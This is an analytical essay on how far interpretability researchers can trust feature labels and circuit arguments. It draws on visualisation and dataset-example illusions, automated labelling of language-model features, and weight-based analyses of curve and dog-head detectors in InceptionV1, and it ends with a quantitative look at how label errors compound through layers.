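Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations depict almost anything, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs hardly changes. This is possible because the visualisations are optimised images, which differ so much from photographs that a network can process the two separately. A visualisation is therefore weak evidence for an auditor who didn't train the network.

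They then examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They compared its activations for a visualisation of a class, such as "cat", with its activations for photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a picture of "cat" resembled real cats no more than it resembled pizzas or aeroplanes. It rose only towards the end of the network.

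The check covered only the final layer's neurons, whose classes the training task fixes in advance, so it isn't direct evidence about neuron 409. It does show that an image can strongly excite a neuron through a different route than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and always combining them with other evidence such as dataset examples.

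### One neuron, three labels

Dataset examples can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. On a set of questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On a set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each dataset on its own would have suggested a convincing label for the neuron.

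The team then had two annotators look for patterns in the top ten sentences of 25 randomly chosen neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets, and the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the layer produced patterns about as often, in 82% of sets, while only 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences had one. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction will probably have something in common. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a direction is a feature, let alone that its label is right.

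### Labels written by language models

Learned dictionaries for language models often contain between a hundred thousand and ten million features, too many for people to label by hand. Usually, a second language model reads the texts that most activate a feature and writes a short description of it. Another model then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature.

Such labels describe only what makes a feature fire. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on sentences about business and competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. The input and the effect are related, since the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but a label that described only one of them would be inadequate.

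They compared the usual labels with labels based on a feature's effect on the output. For some of the latter, they multiplied the feature's direction by the model's final weights to find which tokens it favours. For others, they amplified the feature and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. They evaluated the labels on about 12,000 features (neurons as well as dictionary features) from four language models, with two tests:

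- In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five had the higher average activation.
- In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote text, and did the same with two random features. The label passed if a judge model could use it to pick out the right text from the three.

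Labels from activating texts did better on the input test and labels from effects did better on the output test, often by up to 15% to 30%. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. *From Input to Output* (2026) extends this with an automatic agent that investigates both what activates a feature and what the feature affects. It grades output labels by the measured effects of interventions, because in a model's middle layers neither the activating texts nor the shortcut through the final weights reliably predicts those effects.

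A label can overstate even what inputs a feature responds to. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that fire more on text containing reasoning than on other text, and so might be labeled "reasoning". They inserted a few of the tokens associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features still fired. Many of them seem to respond to words that often accompany reasoning, much as a "clock" neuron may respond to curves rather than clocks.

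A label can also be accurate but too vague to identify a feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 dictionary features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, spread over 18 layers of two language models. Some sharing is harmless, since two models may both have a feature for plural nouns. But the experts' notes show that some of these features fire mainly in algebra or in scientific writing, which the label leaves out. McCann expects automatic labels to be worse, though he didn't test any. He also cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that labels score about as well for dictionaries fitted to transformers with random weights as for those fitted to trained ones. So a high score isn't enough to show that the model learned the feature.

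Some newer methods describe a model's whole internal state in a sentence, then check the sentence by reconstructing the activations from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a sentence can contain enough information for the reconstruction and still be false about what the state does. A false clause will score as well as a true one if its wording leads to nearly the same activations. Pictures have the same weakness, since an image can excite a neuron without correctly showing what the neuron detects.

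### A label as a hypothesis

Defenders of labels can accept most of this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP (2026)*, a survey, calls a feature's description a hypothesis about its behaviour. It notes that a description of the feature's inputs and a description of its outputs lead to different predictions and need different tests. Olah and colleagues also want claims about features and circuits to be falsifiable. On this view, the clocks, the spoon and the inserted tokens show the method working as it should, because someone proposed a label and then looked for cases that would prove it wrong.

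That's a good defence of labels that have been through such tests, but it doesn't cover the many that haven't. Olah and colleagues are less strict about the dog-head neuron than about curves, and call a visualisation plus dataset examples "already quite a strong argument". "Dog head" is a sensible first guess for neuron 409, but given what happened with unit 143, those two kinds of evidence don't show how much the neuron depends on the snout.

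Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that curve detectors really detect curves. Four come from visualisations, photographs, drawings and rotation, and the other three from the weights. They expect the arguments from weights to remain easy to apply to high-level features, for which suitable test images are laborious to make.

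## How is a detector read off the weights?

Olah and colleagues make three arguments from the weights, about how a network builds a detector, how later neurons use it, and whether someone who understands its construction can rewrite it from scratch. Unlike a picture, the weights show which inputs make a neuron fire less and the position of every input.

### Curves built from smaller curves

The curve detectors in layer 3b get most of their input from line detectors and from smaller, cruder curve detectors in layer 3a. A 5×5 grid of weights joins each early curve detector to each full one. When the two have the same orientation, Olah and colleagues found, the strong positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. Here is a made-up grid for a full detector of arches, which are curves shaped like the top of a circle:

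$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&2&3&2&0\\ 2&0&0&0&2\\ 1&-1&-1&-1&1\\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the early arch detector has an activation of 1 at each of the three positions along the top of the arch, it adds 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 to the full detector's total. If it has the same activation at the three positions inside the arch instead, it subtracts 3. So a small arch raises the total only where it could be part of the larger one. If the early detector's orientation differs slightly from the larger arch's, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that it fits better.

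Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the curve. The feature visualisation doesn't show this inhibition, because an image optimised to raise the activation leaves out anything that would lower it. The neuron's responses to photographs confirm that the inhibition matters. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that neuron 379's total before ReLU is above zero in only 11% of cases. The photographs with the lowest totals had curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation.

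The inhibition may also explain why the full detectors lack what *Curve Detectors* calls echoes, the early detectors' weak responses to curves facing the opposite way. Suppose each early detector gives 1 for its own orientation and 0.3 for the opposite one. A full detector with a single weight of 1 from the matching early detector would inherit the echo of 0.3. If it also has a weight of −1 from the early detector for the opposite orientation, a curve facing the right way gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and one facing the wrong way gives ReLU(0.3 − 1) = 0, so the echo is gone.

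Researchers can also use the weights to work out why a particular photograph made the neuron fire. They multiply each upstream activation by its weight, so an early detector with an activation of 4 and a weight of 2 contributes 8. The team used this method to find the faint curves in photographs that one member had sorted as unrelated.

The weights leaving the curve detectors are also evidence of what they detect. These weights connect them to detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces in the next layer. Those connections count against reading them as clock detectors, which would be of little use for detecting spirals. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that the pattern of weights that combines small curves into a small circle early in the network is repeated later to combine large curves into a large circle. But this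 evidence doesn't fix the label precisely. The 3b detectors also respond more strongly to curves with different colours on the two sides, and a detector for curved colour boundaries would be about as useful for building circles as a detector for curves in general.

### Windows above wheels

A feature visualisation of the car detector in layer 4c may show wheels at the bottom, but the neuron might respond just as well to wheels at the top. *Visualizing Weights* describes a way to check whether the arrangement of the parts matters. At each of the 25 positions in the neuron's window, the weights from all the upstream neurons form a list of numbers, which is a direction in the upstream layer. Researchers can make a feature visualisation of each direction, which gives a 5×5 grid of small pictures. For a car neuron, *Visualizing Weights* found features for car windows above features for wheels.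 The method fails when one position responds to several very different things, because a single picture can't show them all.

The published diagram of the car circuit shows three upstream features, for windows, wheels and car bodies, which cover 3 of the car neuron's 512 grids of weights, or 75 of its 12,800 weights. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) ask what justifies choosing these connections and how much of the car neuron's behaviour would remain without the others.

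Researchers tested whether a small circuit could reproduce a feature's behavior, using 60 features in each of several image classifiers. They removed most of the grids of weights between the pixels and a feature, left the remaining weights unchanged, and compared the feature's activations before and after on 2,000 photographs. In AlexNet, an older classifier, one feature's activations stayed closely correlated with the originals when only 13 of its 12,864 grids remained. Other features deteriorated quickly as grids were removed. A small circuit can therefore account for most of what a feature does on ordinary photographs, but researchers have to measure whether it does so for a given feature.

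The original circuits researchers generally picked the connections with the largest weights. Hamblin and colleagues got better results with scores that also account for how the feature's activation changes when a connection's output or weights change. This makes sense because a connection's contribution depends on its input as well as its weight. A weight of 3 from a neuron whose activation is usually 0.01 usually contributes 0.03, while a weight of 0.5 from a neuron whose activation is usually 2 contributes 1.

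However, they chose the grids and measured the correlation on the same photographs, two from each ImageNet class. If some rare object also made the feature fire, the small circuit could fail to respond to it and still have a correlation close to 1.

In the layer after 4c, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, which makes it much harder to follow.

### Dogs facing left and right

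InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. Its feature visualisation is a head with impossible geometry. A neuron that detects any jumble of eyes, fur and snout could produce that picture, but so could one that detects left-facing and right-facing heads as two separate cases.

The weights suggest that the network handles left- and right-facing heads as two separate cases. Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways across three layers, one for each direction. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, and at the end a neuron takes positive input from both. The positions of the weights also fit this account. Detectors for a head with a neck have their head weights only on the side where the head should be. At the final step, the areas of positive weight for left- and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends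 up in the same place either way.

A toy version shows what the mutual inhibition does. Let *l* and *r* be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place, and let

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}(l - r), \qquad R = \mathrm{ReLU}(r - l), \qquad \text{dog} = L + R$$

| *l* | *r* | *L* | *R* | dog | jumble detector (*l* + *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
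| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both detectors respond equally to an ordinary head, but when the evidence points both ways at once, the toy circuit gives 0 and the jumble detector gives its highest value. In logic, the toy circuit is an XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

Olah and colleagues mention that in InceptionV1, eyes, fur and other parts of heads also influence the later head detectors by more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways, but they don't give the size of that influence. If the direct routes added 0.3 for each of *l* and *r*, the output would be 1.3 for an ordinary head and 0.6 for the contradictory one. Both explanations may therefore be partly true of the real neuron.

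When Olah ablated the right-facing head-and-neck detector, the network misclassified animals facing right. This supports the two-case reading, because if the network had only jumble detectors, removing one should have done about as much harm to animals facing left. A more convincing test would compare error rates for the two directions and use the weights to predict the size of the change before the edit. *Zoom In* sets roughly that standard when it says that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do.

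### Multiplying through the layers in between

So far the weights have joined neurons in neighbouring layers. Researchers often want to know how a neuron affects one two or more layers later, and for this they use expanded weights, which they get by multiplying the weight matrices in between as if there were no nonlinearities. For neuron *i*, a later neuron *j* and the neurons *k* between them, the expanded weight is

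$$W_{ij} = \sum_k w_{ik}\,w_{kj}$$

If *i* reaches *j* by two routes, each through one neuron, with weights of 2 then 3 on the first and 1 then −4 on the second, the expanded weight is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−4) = 2.

Expanding a detector's weights back through more than one layer can reveal something that no single layer does. Neuron 208 in layer 3b detects black and white at the centre of its window. Its strongest inputs come from neurons in 3a that detect a contrast between black-and-white areas and coloured ones, but it isn't obvious from a list of these neurons what they do together. *Visualizing Weights* expands the weights back one more layer and shows that the inputs together amount to a test for the absence of colour in the centre.

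The 5×5 grids for the curve detectors are expanded weights too. In InceptionV1, a 1×1 convolution first combines the previous layer's many channels into a few, so the 5×5 convolution needs less computation. The few neurons in this bottleneck hold so much information that they are often polysemantic, so researchers prefer to skip them. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores one ReLU. Calculations of how much each early curve detector contributed on a particular photograph also ignore it.

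Ignoring a ReLU can be harmless, but sometimes it hides the most important thing a circuit does. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of neuron 345 in layer 3b, which detects boundaries between objects. One sign of a boundary is fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. The neuron responds whichever side has the texture. Upstream of it are separate detectors for texture on the left and texture on the right. Let $h_L$ and $h_R$ be the activation of a texture neuron on each side, and let

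$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_L - h_R), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_R - h_L), \qquad \text{boundary} = A + B$$

The expanded weight from the texture neuron on the left to the boundary detector is

$$1 \times 1 + (-1) \times 1 = 0$$

and it is also 0 on the right. Someone reading these weights would conclude that texture has no effect on the boundary detector. But if the right side is smooth ($h_R$ = 0), raising $h_L$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. If the right side is textured ($h_R$ = 1), the same change lowers the output from 1 to 0. Texture on the left has a large effect in both cases, but in opposite directions.

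The mistake comes from dropping the ReLU. With texture only on the left, *A* is 1, and without the ReLU *B* would be −1, so they would cancel. In the real network, the ReLU turns *B*'s −1 into 0, so *A* alone excites the boundary detector. The toy dog circuit has the same equations, so anyone who multiplied straight through its left and right pathways would wrongly conclude that neither kind of head influenced the dog detector.

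*Visualizing Weights* suggests replacing the single number with gradients, which depend on the input. In the example, the gradient of the output with respect to $h_L$ is 1 when the left side has more texture and −1 when the right side does. Researchers could look for the largest gradient that any input produces, compute the gradient for one photograph, or sort the gradients from many photographs into a few typical cases. Any of these would reveal the influence that is missing from the expanded weight. But researchers would then need to know which inputs to consider, which reading the weights was supposed to make unnecessary.

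### A curve detector written by hand

If researchers understand how the curve detectors work, they should be able to build them without training. Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors, and Nick Cammarata later extended the work. Olah calls it a clean-room reimplementation, a software term for a replacement that engineers write from a description of a program, without copying its code. The early neurons detect edges, and later ones combine these into lines and small curves, and then into full curves.

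The original curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters. In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said it was probably the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood. A short program can produce so many weights because the circuit is highly symmetrical. The ten curve detectors are rotated copies of one another, and the weights between two of these neurons depend mainly on the angle between their orientations. In an idealised case with ten early and ten full detectors, there are 100 pairs but only ten possible angles. A person who understands ten grids of weights can therefore get the other 90 by rotating them. Over the whole circuit, symmetry reduces how much a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

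That leaves the equivalent of about 1,000 parameters, fewer than in the largest of the AlgZoo models that ARC says nobody can fully understand. The two claims are compatible because Olah's team accepted an explanation that leaves many small weights unexplained. The symmetry is only approximate. Olah and colleagues say they selected the curve detectors in their diagrams for clean weights and even spacing, so the rest are presumably messier.

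*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-written detectors with the natural ones on artificial curves. The two gave approximately the same responses over a range of radii and orientations. The hand-written detectors did less well with colours and textures, which the natural detectors mostly ignore. Neel Nanda, in his list of open problems *200 COP in MI*, adds that the researchers put the hand-written neurons into InceptionV1 and "(mostly)" recovered its original performance, though he gives no figure. His open problems include finding out how much of that performance a version with colour could recover, and applying causal scrubbing to the circuit. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test in which researchers replace activations with values from other inputs, choosing replacements that should make no difference if the explanation is right.

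The imitation shows that the algorithm the team described is enough to produce similar responses to simple curves. It doesn't establish that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm, since differently built networks can give the same responses. The evidence that it does is in the trained weights, where the tangent curves and the opposing inhibition appear without anyone having put them there. I think the two kinds of evidence are much stronger together, but both mostly concern the large weights.

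Small weights can matter if there are enough of them. Suppose three strong inputs add 3 to a neuron's total, and 500 other inputs have weights of 0.01 or −0.01, half of each. If all 500 have an activation of 1, their contributions cancel. But if an image activates only the 250 with positive weights, they add 2.5, almost as much as the three strong inputs. Such images might be very rare, and a test with artificial curves would be unlikely to include one. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of firing in the weights, but they say there are many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. *Visualizing Weights* leaves open how much of the explanation lies in these weights, and suggests that polysemantic neurons are a reason to suspect it could be a lot.

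The hand-written network also copies only the curve detectors that are single neurons. It leaves out the ones that *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found with sparse autoencoders.

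## Why does each detector depend on those beneath it, and where can the regress stop?

The dog-head circuit looks convincing partly because its inputs already have the labels "snout", "eye" and "fur". Step by step, the worry about relying on those labels goes like this:

1. A weight in the middle of a network means something to a person only if they know what the features at both ends respond to.
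2. So a weight-based argument that neuron 409 detects dog heads assumes that the neurons feeding it detect snouts, eyes and fur.
3. If the case for "snout" also comes from weights, it assumes labels for the neurons that feed the snout detector.
4. The same goes for those neurons, and for the ones beneath them.
5. So nobody can trust the label "dog head" without first justifying every label below it.

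In his 2020 talk, Olah accepts the first step but doesn't go on to the fifth. He planned to understand the neurons before reading the weights. If the labels come from pictures, photographs and drawings, the condition in step 3 is false and the regress doesn't start.

His group began publishing circuits before it understood all the neurons. At that point it claimed to understand about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision. If "early vision" means the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons, then about 845 of the understood neurons were early ones, and the other 2,155 made up 24% of the 8,944 later neurons. If a late detector's five strongest inputs were drawn at random from the later neurons, the chance that the group understood all five would be $0.24^5$, less than one in a thousand. The odds are much better for published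 circuits, because real inputs aren't random draws and researchers naturally publish the circuits they can read. But for an arbitrary high-level neuron, the group probably lacked some of the labels that a weight-based argument needs.

The fifth step also treats two kinds of dependence as one. Neuron 409's activation depends on the neurons beneath it, however they are labeled. But the label "dog head" is a claim about which images make neuron 409 fire, so it could be true even if every label beneath it were wrong.

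*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the part of the system that carries the information, from its content, what that information is about. Weights connect these vehicles, whose contents are described by labels. Philosophers still disagree about what makes a vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. If it is the vehicle's relation to the incoming images, a researcher can investigate that relation directly. The regress is then a problem for one kind of evidence, and the fifth step holds only for someone who has no other kind.

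### Down to the pixels

A network has a finite number of layers, and the first takes pixel values, which nobody has to interpret, so the pixels look like a good place to stop. Stopping there resembles foundationalism, the view that chains of justification end in beliefs that need no support from other beliefs.

One could even skip the labels in between. For a neuron in the third layer of a simple network, substituting each layer into the next gives

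$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x + b_1) + b_2\right) + b_3\right)$$

This formula contains only the pixels *x* and the trained numbers, and it is exact for every image, but it only restates the network's computation. On any one photograph, each ReLU either passes its total on or outputs zero, so if the neuron fires, the formula reduces to a constant plus a weighted sum of pixel values. A neuron that sees the whole of InceptionV1's input could need 150,528 weights. Another photograph turns on different ReLUs and gives a different sum. Even 40 ReLUs can have $2^{40}$ on-off combinations, or about 1.1 trillion.

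According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in the data. The description "eyes above a snout, with fur around them" covers a vast number of images in a few words, while a trillion weighted sums don't compress anything. So a researcher who drops the labels to escape the regress also loses the explanation. To get from the formula back to the word "snout", the researcher has to recognise what the formula picks out, and the formula alone isn't enough for that.

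Composition works over short distances. Expanding one extra layer showed that neuron 208 in layer 3b detects an absence of colour, and symmetry made the curve circuit short enough to write by hand. Near the input, the pixels alone can therefore almost justify a detector's label. I don't see how they could for a dog head detector, because the expression is much longer and no one has found a comparable symmetry to shorten it.

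### Up to the output

The same kind of chain also runs forward, toward the output. Olah and colleagues call a later neuron that relies on an earlier one its client, so a circle detector is a client of the curve detectors. They count a feature's clients as evidence for its label. But labelling a neuron a snout detector because dog-head detectors use it assumes that those clients really are dog-head detectors. If the evidence for that is their own clients, then those clients' labels need support too, and so on until the output.

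Tracing a feature forward can stop at the network's final scores, because they have names such as "beagle". But these names are less reliable than the meanings of pixel values. A pixel's red value is by definition the amount of red at that position, whereas "beagle" is the answer that training rewarded. If nearly every beagle in the training photographs wore a collar, the score might rise for collars too. Tracing a feature to "beagle" therefore shows which answer the feature supports, but not necessarily which property of the image it responds to.

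A researcher can label a detector in the middle of the network, far from both the input and the output, using the weights that connect it to the layers below and above. If the researcher uses nothing else, the reasoning may be circular. For example, they might call one neuron a snout detector because it feeds a dog-head detector, and call the other a dog-head detector because a snout detector feeds it.

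### Testing each label separately

Direct tests avoid this circularity. Olah's team drew curves and measured how strongly neuron 379 fired, and the result didn't depend on how anyone had labeled the neurons in the layer below. If a researcher tested every label in a circuit this way, each label would have its own evidence, and the researcher could read the circuit's weights without any regress.

These tests are the most straightforward answer to the regress, and their main drawback is effort. They are easy to run for curves but laborious for heads, which is why Olah and colleagues expected weight-based arguments to be so valuable higher up. But reading the weights of a high-level neuron takes little effort only if its inputs already have reliable labels, and in the later layers those inputs are fairly high-level features too. Weight-based arguments therefore save less effort than they seem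 to, because the work of labeling those inputs is left out.

Even so, nobody has to test every layer. If drawings have established that certain neurons in 3b detect curves, an argument about a later detector can start from there. The dispute about layers 1 to 3a matters only for explaining why those neurons detect curves.

### Can the pieces of evidence hold each other up?

Coherentism, another view in the theory of knowledge, holds that beliefs don't need a bottom layer because they support one another as parts of a system that fits together. Williams and colleagues describe something similar in the philosophy of science. They report that, according to long-standing accounts of mechanistic explanation, researchers should look "down, around and up", and they criticise interpretability researchers for underusing behavioural evidence.

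For a curve detector, looking down shows small curves arranged along a larger one, looking up shows circle detectors, and looking around shows a neuron that fires for drawn curves. Each finding could have come out differently. Suppose each is four times as likely if the label is right as if it is wrong. Three independent findings would then raise even odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. But if all three rely on the same doubtful label somewhere, they may provide little more evidence than one, which would raise even odds to only 4 to 1, or 80%.

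It's easy to invent a set of labels that fits together and is false. Someone might label a neuron "dog head" and its inputs "snout", "eyes" and "fur". Someone else could label them "teddy-bear face", "stitched nose", "glass eyes" and "plush", and change the label of a later neuron that uses the first from "dog" to "toy". The weights would make as much sense as before, because all the labels changed together and the nose is still below the eyes, with plush all around. Testing the neuron on a photograph of a real dog would settle the matter. Coherence is therefore good evidence only when some of the labels have been checked against actual images, and then much of the evidence comes from the images.

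Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives another reason to distrust a good fit. Researchers who begin with a plausible hypothesis can easily find illusory support for it, because a network contains so much computation that correlates with it. In his example, researchers fit a linear probe to the layer just before the dog-head detector. The probe is a weighted sum of the layer's activations that predicts whether a photograph contains a dog's head. It may predict very well even if the layer contains only detectors for snouts, eyes and fur, with nothing that combines them. In that case the probe does the combining, and its success gives misleading support to the hypothesis that the layer contains a dog-head detector.

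### Stopping where the question is answered

Scientists rarely trace a mechanism down to fundamental physics. In an influential 2000 article, the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver wrote that descriptions of mechanisms "bottom out" in components that a field accepts as basic for its purposes. Different fields stop in different places. Williams and colleagues give the example of a neuron in the brain, whose firing one scientist treats as a simple event and another explains by the opening and closing of ion channels. They argue that no level is uniquely mechanistic, and that which level matters most depends largely on the researchers' goals.

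How far back to trace neuron 409 therefore depends on the question. Explaining why a network confuses two breeds with similar ears may require tracing only as far as "ear". Predicting whether a teddy bear will set off the dog-head detector requires knowing what the ear and snout neurons respond to, which means tracing at least one layer further or testing those neurons on toys.

*Mechanistic?* (2024) gives a similar reason for stopping above the lowest level. It draws on causal abstraction, the theory that a coarser causal model can be a faithful simplification of the true one. An explanation is faithful only if its labels are correct, and a researcher can't make them correct by deciding which ones the explanation needs. A neuroscientist can stop at ion channels because other people have studied them in great detail, but researchers labeled some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1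 after studying them for only a few minutes.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat the level of an explanation (a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a whole population) as a hypothesis to test against the levels next to it. They suggest that researchers who find a neuron that responds selectively to something should check whether the computation is still present in the rest of the population. They cite work on the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still decode information about an animal's task after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it. If the same happened with a snout neuron, an explanation based on that neuron alone would be incomplete.

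Hu and colleagues recommend checking the neighbouring levels rather than searching all of them, revising the explanation if necessary, and returning to the original question. This seems to me a sensible way to decide where to stop, though it leaves open how much evidence is enough at each level.

### Circuits as axioms

Olah's more ambitious answer is that circuits can be the foundation for every other claim about a network. *Zoom In* calls them a possible "epistemic foundation for interpretability". In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares studying small circuits to reducing complicated mathematics to simple axioms. He says the pieces are so small that claims about them reduce to basic mathematics and logic.

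In *Interpretability Dreams* he calls the foundation a fallback, not the level at which people should always work. Mathematicians seldom reason from the axioms, and programmers seldom think in machine instructions, but both can do so, with effort, to check a doubtful claim. He hopes researchers will find larger structures in networks, comparable to organs in anatomy, and use circuits to confirm that these are real. In the interview he adds that someone who finds a problem with the heart doesn't have to analyse the foot.

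On this view, trusting the "dog head" detector requires that someone could trace it to the pixels if a dispute arose, not that anyone has already done so. Infinitists, who think that chains of justification have no last member, similarly say that a person must have a further reason available but need not have gone through them all. A network has a finite number of layers, so nobody needs an infinite chain of detectors.

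The comparison with axioms fits a circuit's arithmetic but not its labels. We can prove mathematically that $\mathrm{ReLU}(2n_1 + 2n_2 - 3)$ is zero when either input is zero and the other is at most 1. But the claim that $n_1$ detects windows is empirical, so algebra can't establish it. Since the regress concerns labels, the certainty of the arithmetic doesn't help much with it.

Justification may not run only from the foundations up in mathematics either. People were sure that 2 + 2 = 4 long before anyone derived it from the axioms of set theory, and one reason to accept those axioms is that they imply such results. Similarly, a well-tested curve detector may be stronger evidence for the labels of the small-curve detectors beneath it than those detectors are for the curve detector's label.

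Hu and colleagues also object that the lower level may be the less stable one. They cite work in which the algorithm a circuit carries out stayed fairly consistent through training and across model sizes while the components carrying it out changed. They also cite a finding that separately trained sparse autoencoders can disagree about individual features but agree about the subspace, the set of directions those features occupy together. If a description of the algorithm still holds when the parts change, it's a little odd to say that our confidence in the algorithm rests on the parts. Olah could reply that any one trained network has fixed weights, so a claim about that network still has to agree with them. I think that's right, but it means the foundation applies only to one network at one moment in training.

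Researchers also disagree about whether the foundation has definite parts. In their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe much of its work as a search for "the true, disentangled features". Williams and colleagues quote this as an example of the unexamined assumption that a network divides into parts in only one correct way. Learned dictionaries are a problem for that assumption because changing their settings produces more or fewer features, some finer than others, and researchers have no principled reason to prefer one set. Axioms that depend on software settings would be a strange foundation, though several different sets might each be good enough to check a particular claim.

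The most serious objection is that the fallback may not be available. *Zoom In* only suggests that, with sufficient effort, researchers could reduce statements about a model's behaviour to statements about circuits. In the talk of the same year, Olah said that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network. In the interview, he called scale the main downside of the approach, since the curve circuit had only 50,000 parameters and the largest language models already had hundreds of billions. A mathematician who doubts a theorem can usually ask for a more detailed proof. If nobody can carry out the corresponding reduction for "this model's dog-head detector ignores teddy bears", the possibility of a foundation doesn't support that claim.

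Not every claim about a detector needs an account of the circuits beneath it. Olah points out that people studied heredity before they knew about DNA, so a large-scale science doesn't have to wait for a small-scale one. He says the small-scale theory supports the larger one within some range of conditions and shows where it will fail. For example, the ideal gas law works until the gas condenses, and predicting when that will happen requires a smaller-scale theory. An account of circuits might do the same for the label "dog head" by showing which unusual images would make it wrong.

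### How errors travel up a chain

How much a long chain of labels should worry us depends on how errors combine. Suppose that an argument goes through five labels, one above the other, and that each is right with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. The chance that all five are right is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

Real circuits branch, which makes it much less likely that every label is right. If each detector depends on three others, five layers contain 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 labels, and the chance that all of them are right is about 0.2%. Detectors share many of their inputs, so the true number would be smaller, but it could easily be more than five.

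The labels' errors are probably not independent, because the same people usually produce all the labels with the same method and photographs, so whatever misleads them about one label may mislead them about others. If each label is right 95% of the time, the chance that all five are right ranges from 75%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 95%, if the errors always do. Errors that occur together therefore make a completely correct chain more likely, but they also make a wrong chain harder to notice, because the mistaken labels may all agree, as they did in the teddy-bear story.

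The product also measures something stricter than most people want to know, which is whether the top label is right. Suppose that a label is right 95% of the time when the one beneath it is right, but still 50% of the time when the one beneath it is wrong. If $p_l$ is the chance that the label at layer *l* is right, then

$$p_{l+1} = 0.95\,p_l + 0.5\,(1 - p_l)$$

Starting from $p_1 = 0.95$, this gives a probability of about 0.91 that the top label, at the fifth layer, is right. The whole chain is still right only 77% of the time. The top label is right more often because a researcher can reach the correct label from a partly mistaken argument.

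Labels can also be slightly wrong rather than simply right or wrong. Let $d_l$ be the largest error at layer *l* in the activations that someone would predict from the labels, on a scale where activations run from 0 to 1. Suppose that each new layer multiplies the existing error by at most *g* and adds at most 0.02 of its own:

$$d_{l+1} \le g\,d_l + 0.02$$

The input has no error, so $d_0 = 0$. After *n* layers, for any *g* other than 1, the error is at most

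$$0.02\cdot\frac{g^n - 1}{g - 1}$$

| Layers | *g* = 0.8 | *g* = 1 | *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

When *g* is below 1, each layer shrinks the error it receives, so the bound still rises but levels off. For *g* = 0.8, it never exceeds 0.1. When *g* is above 1, the bound grows without limit. For *g* = 1.5, it reaches about 2.3 by the tenth layer, which is more than the range of the activations, so the bound is uninformative.

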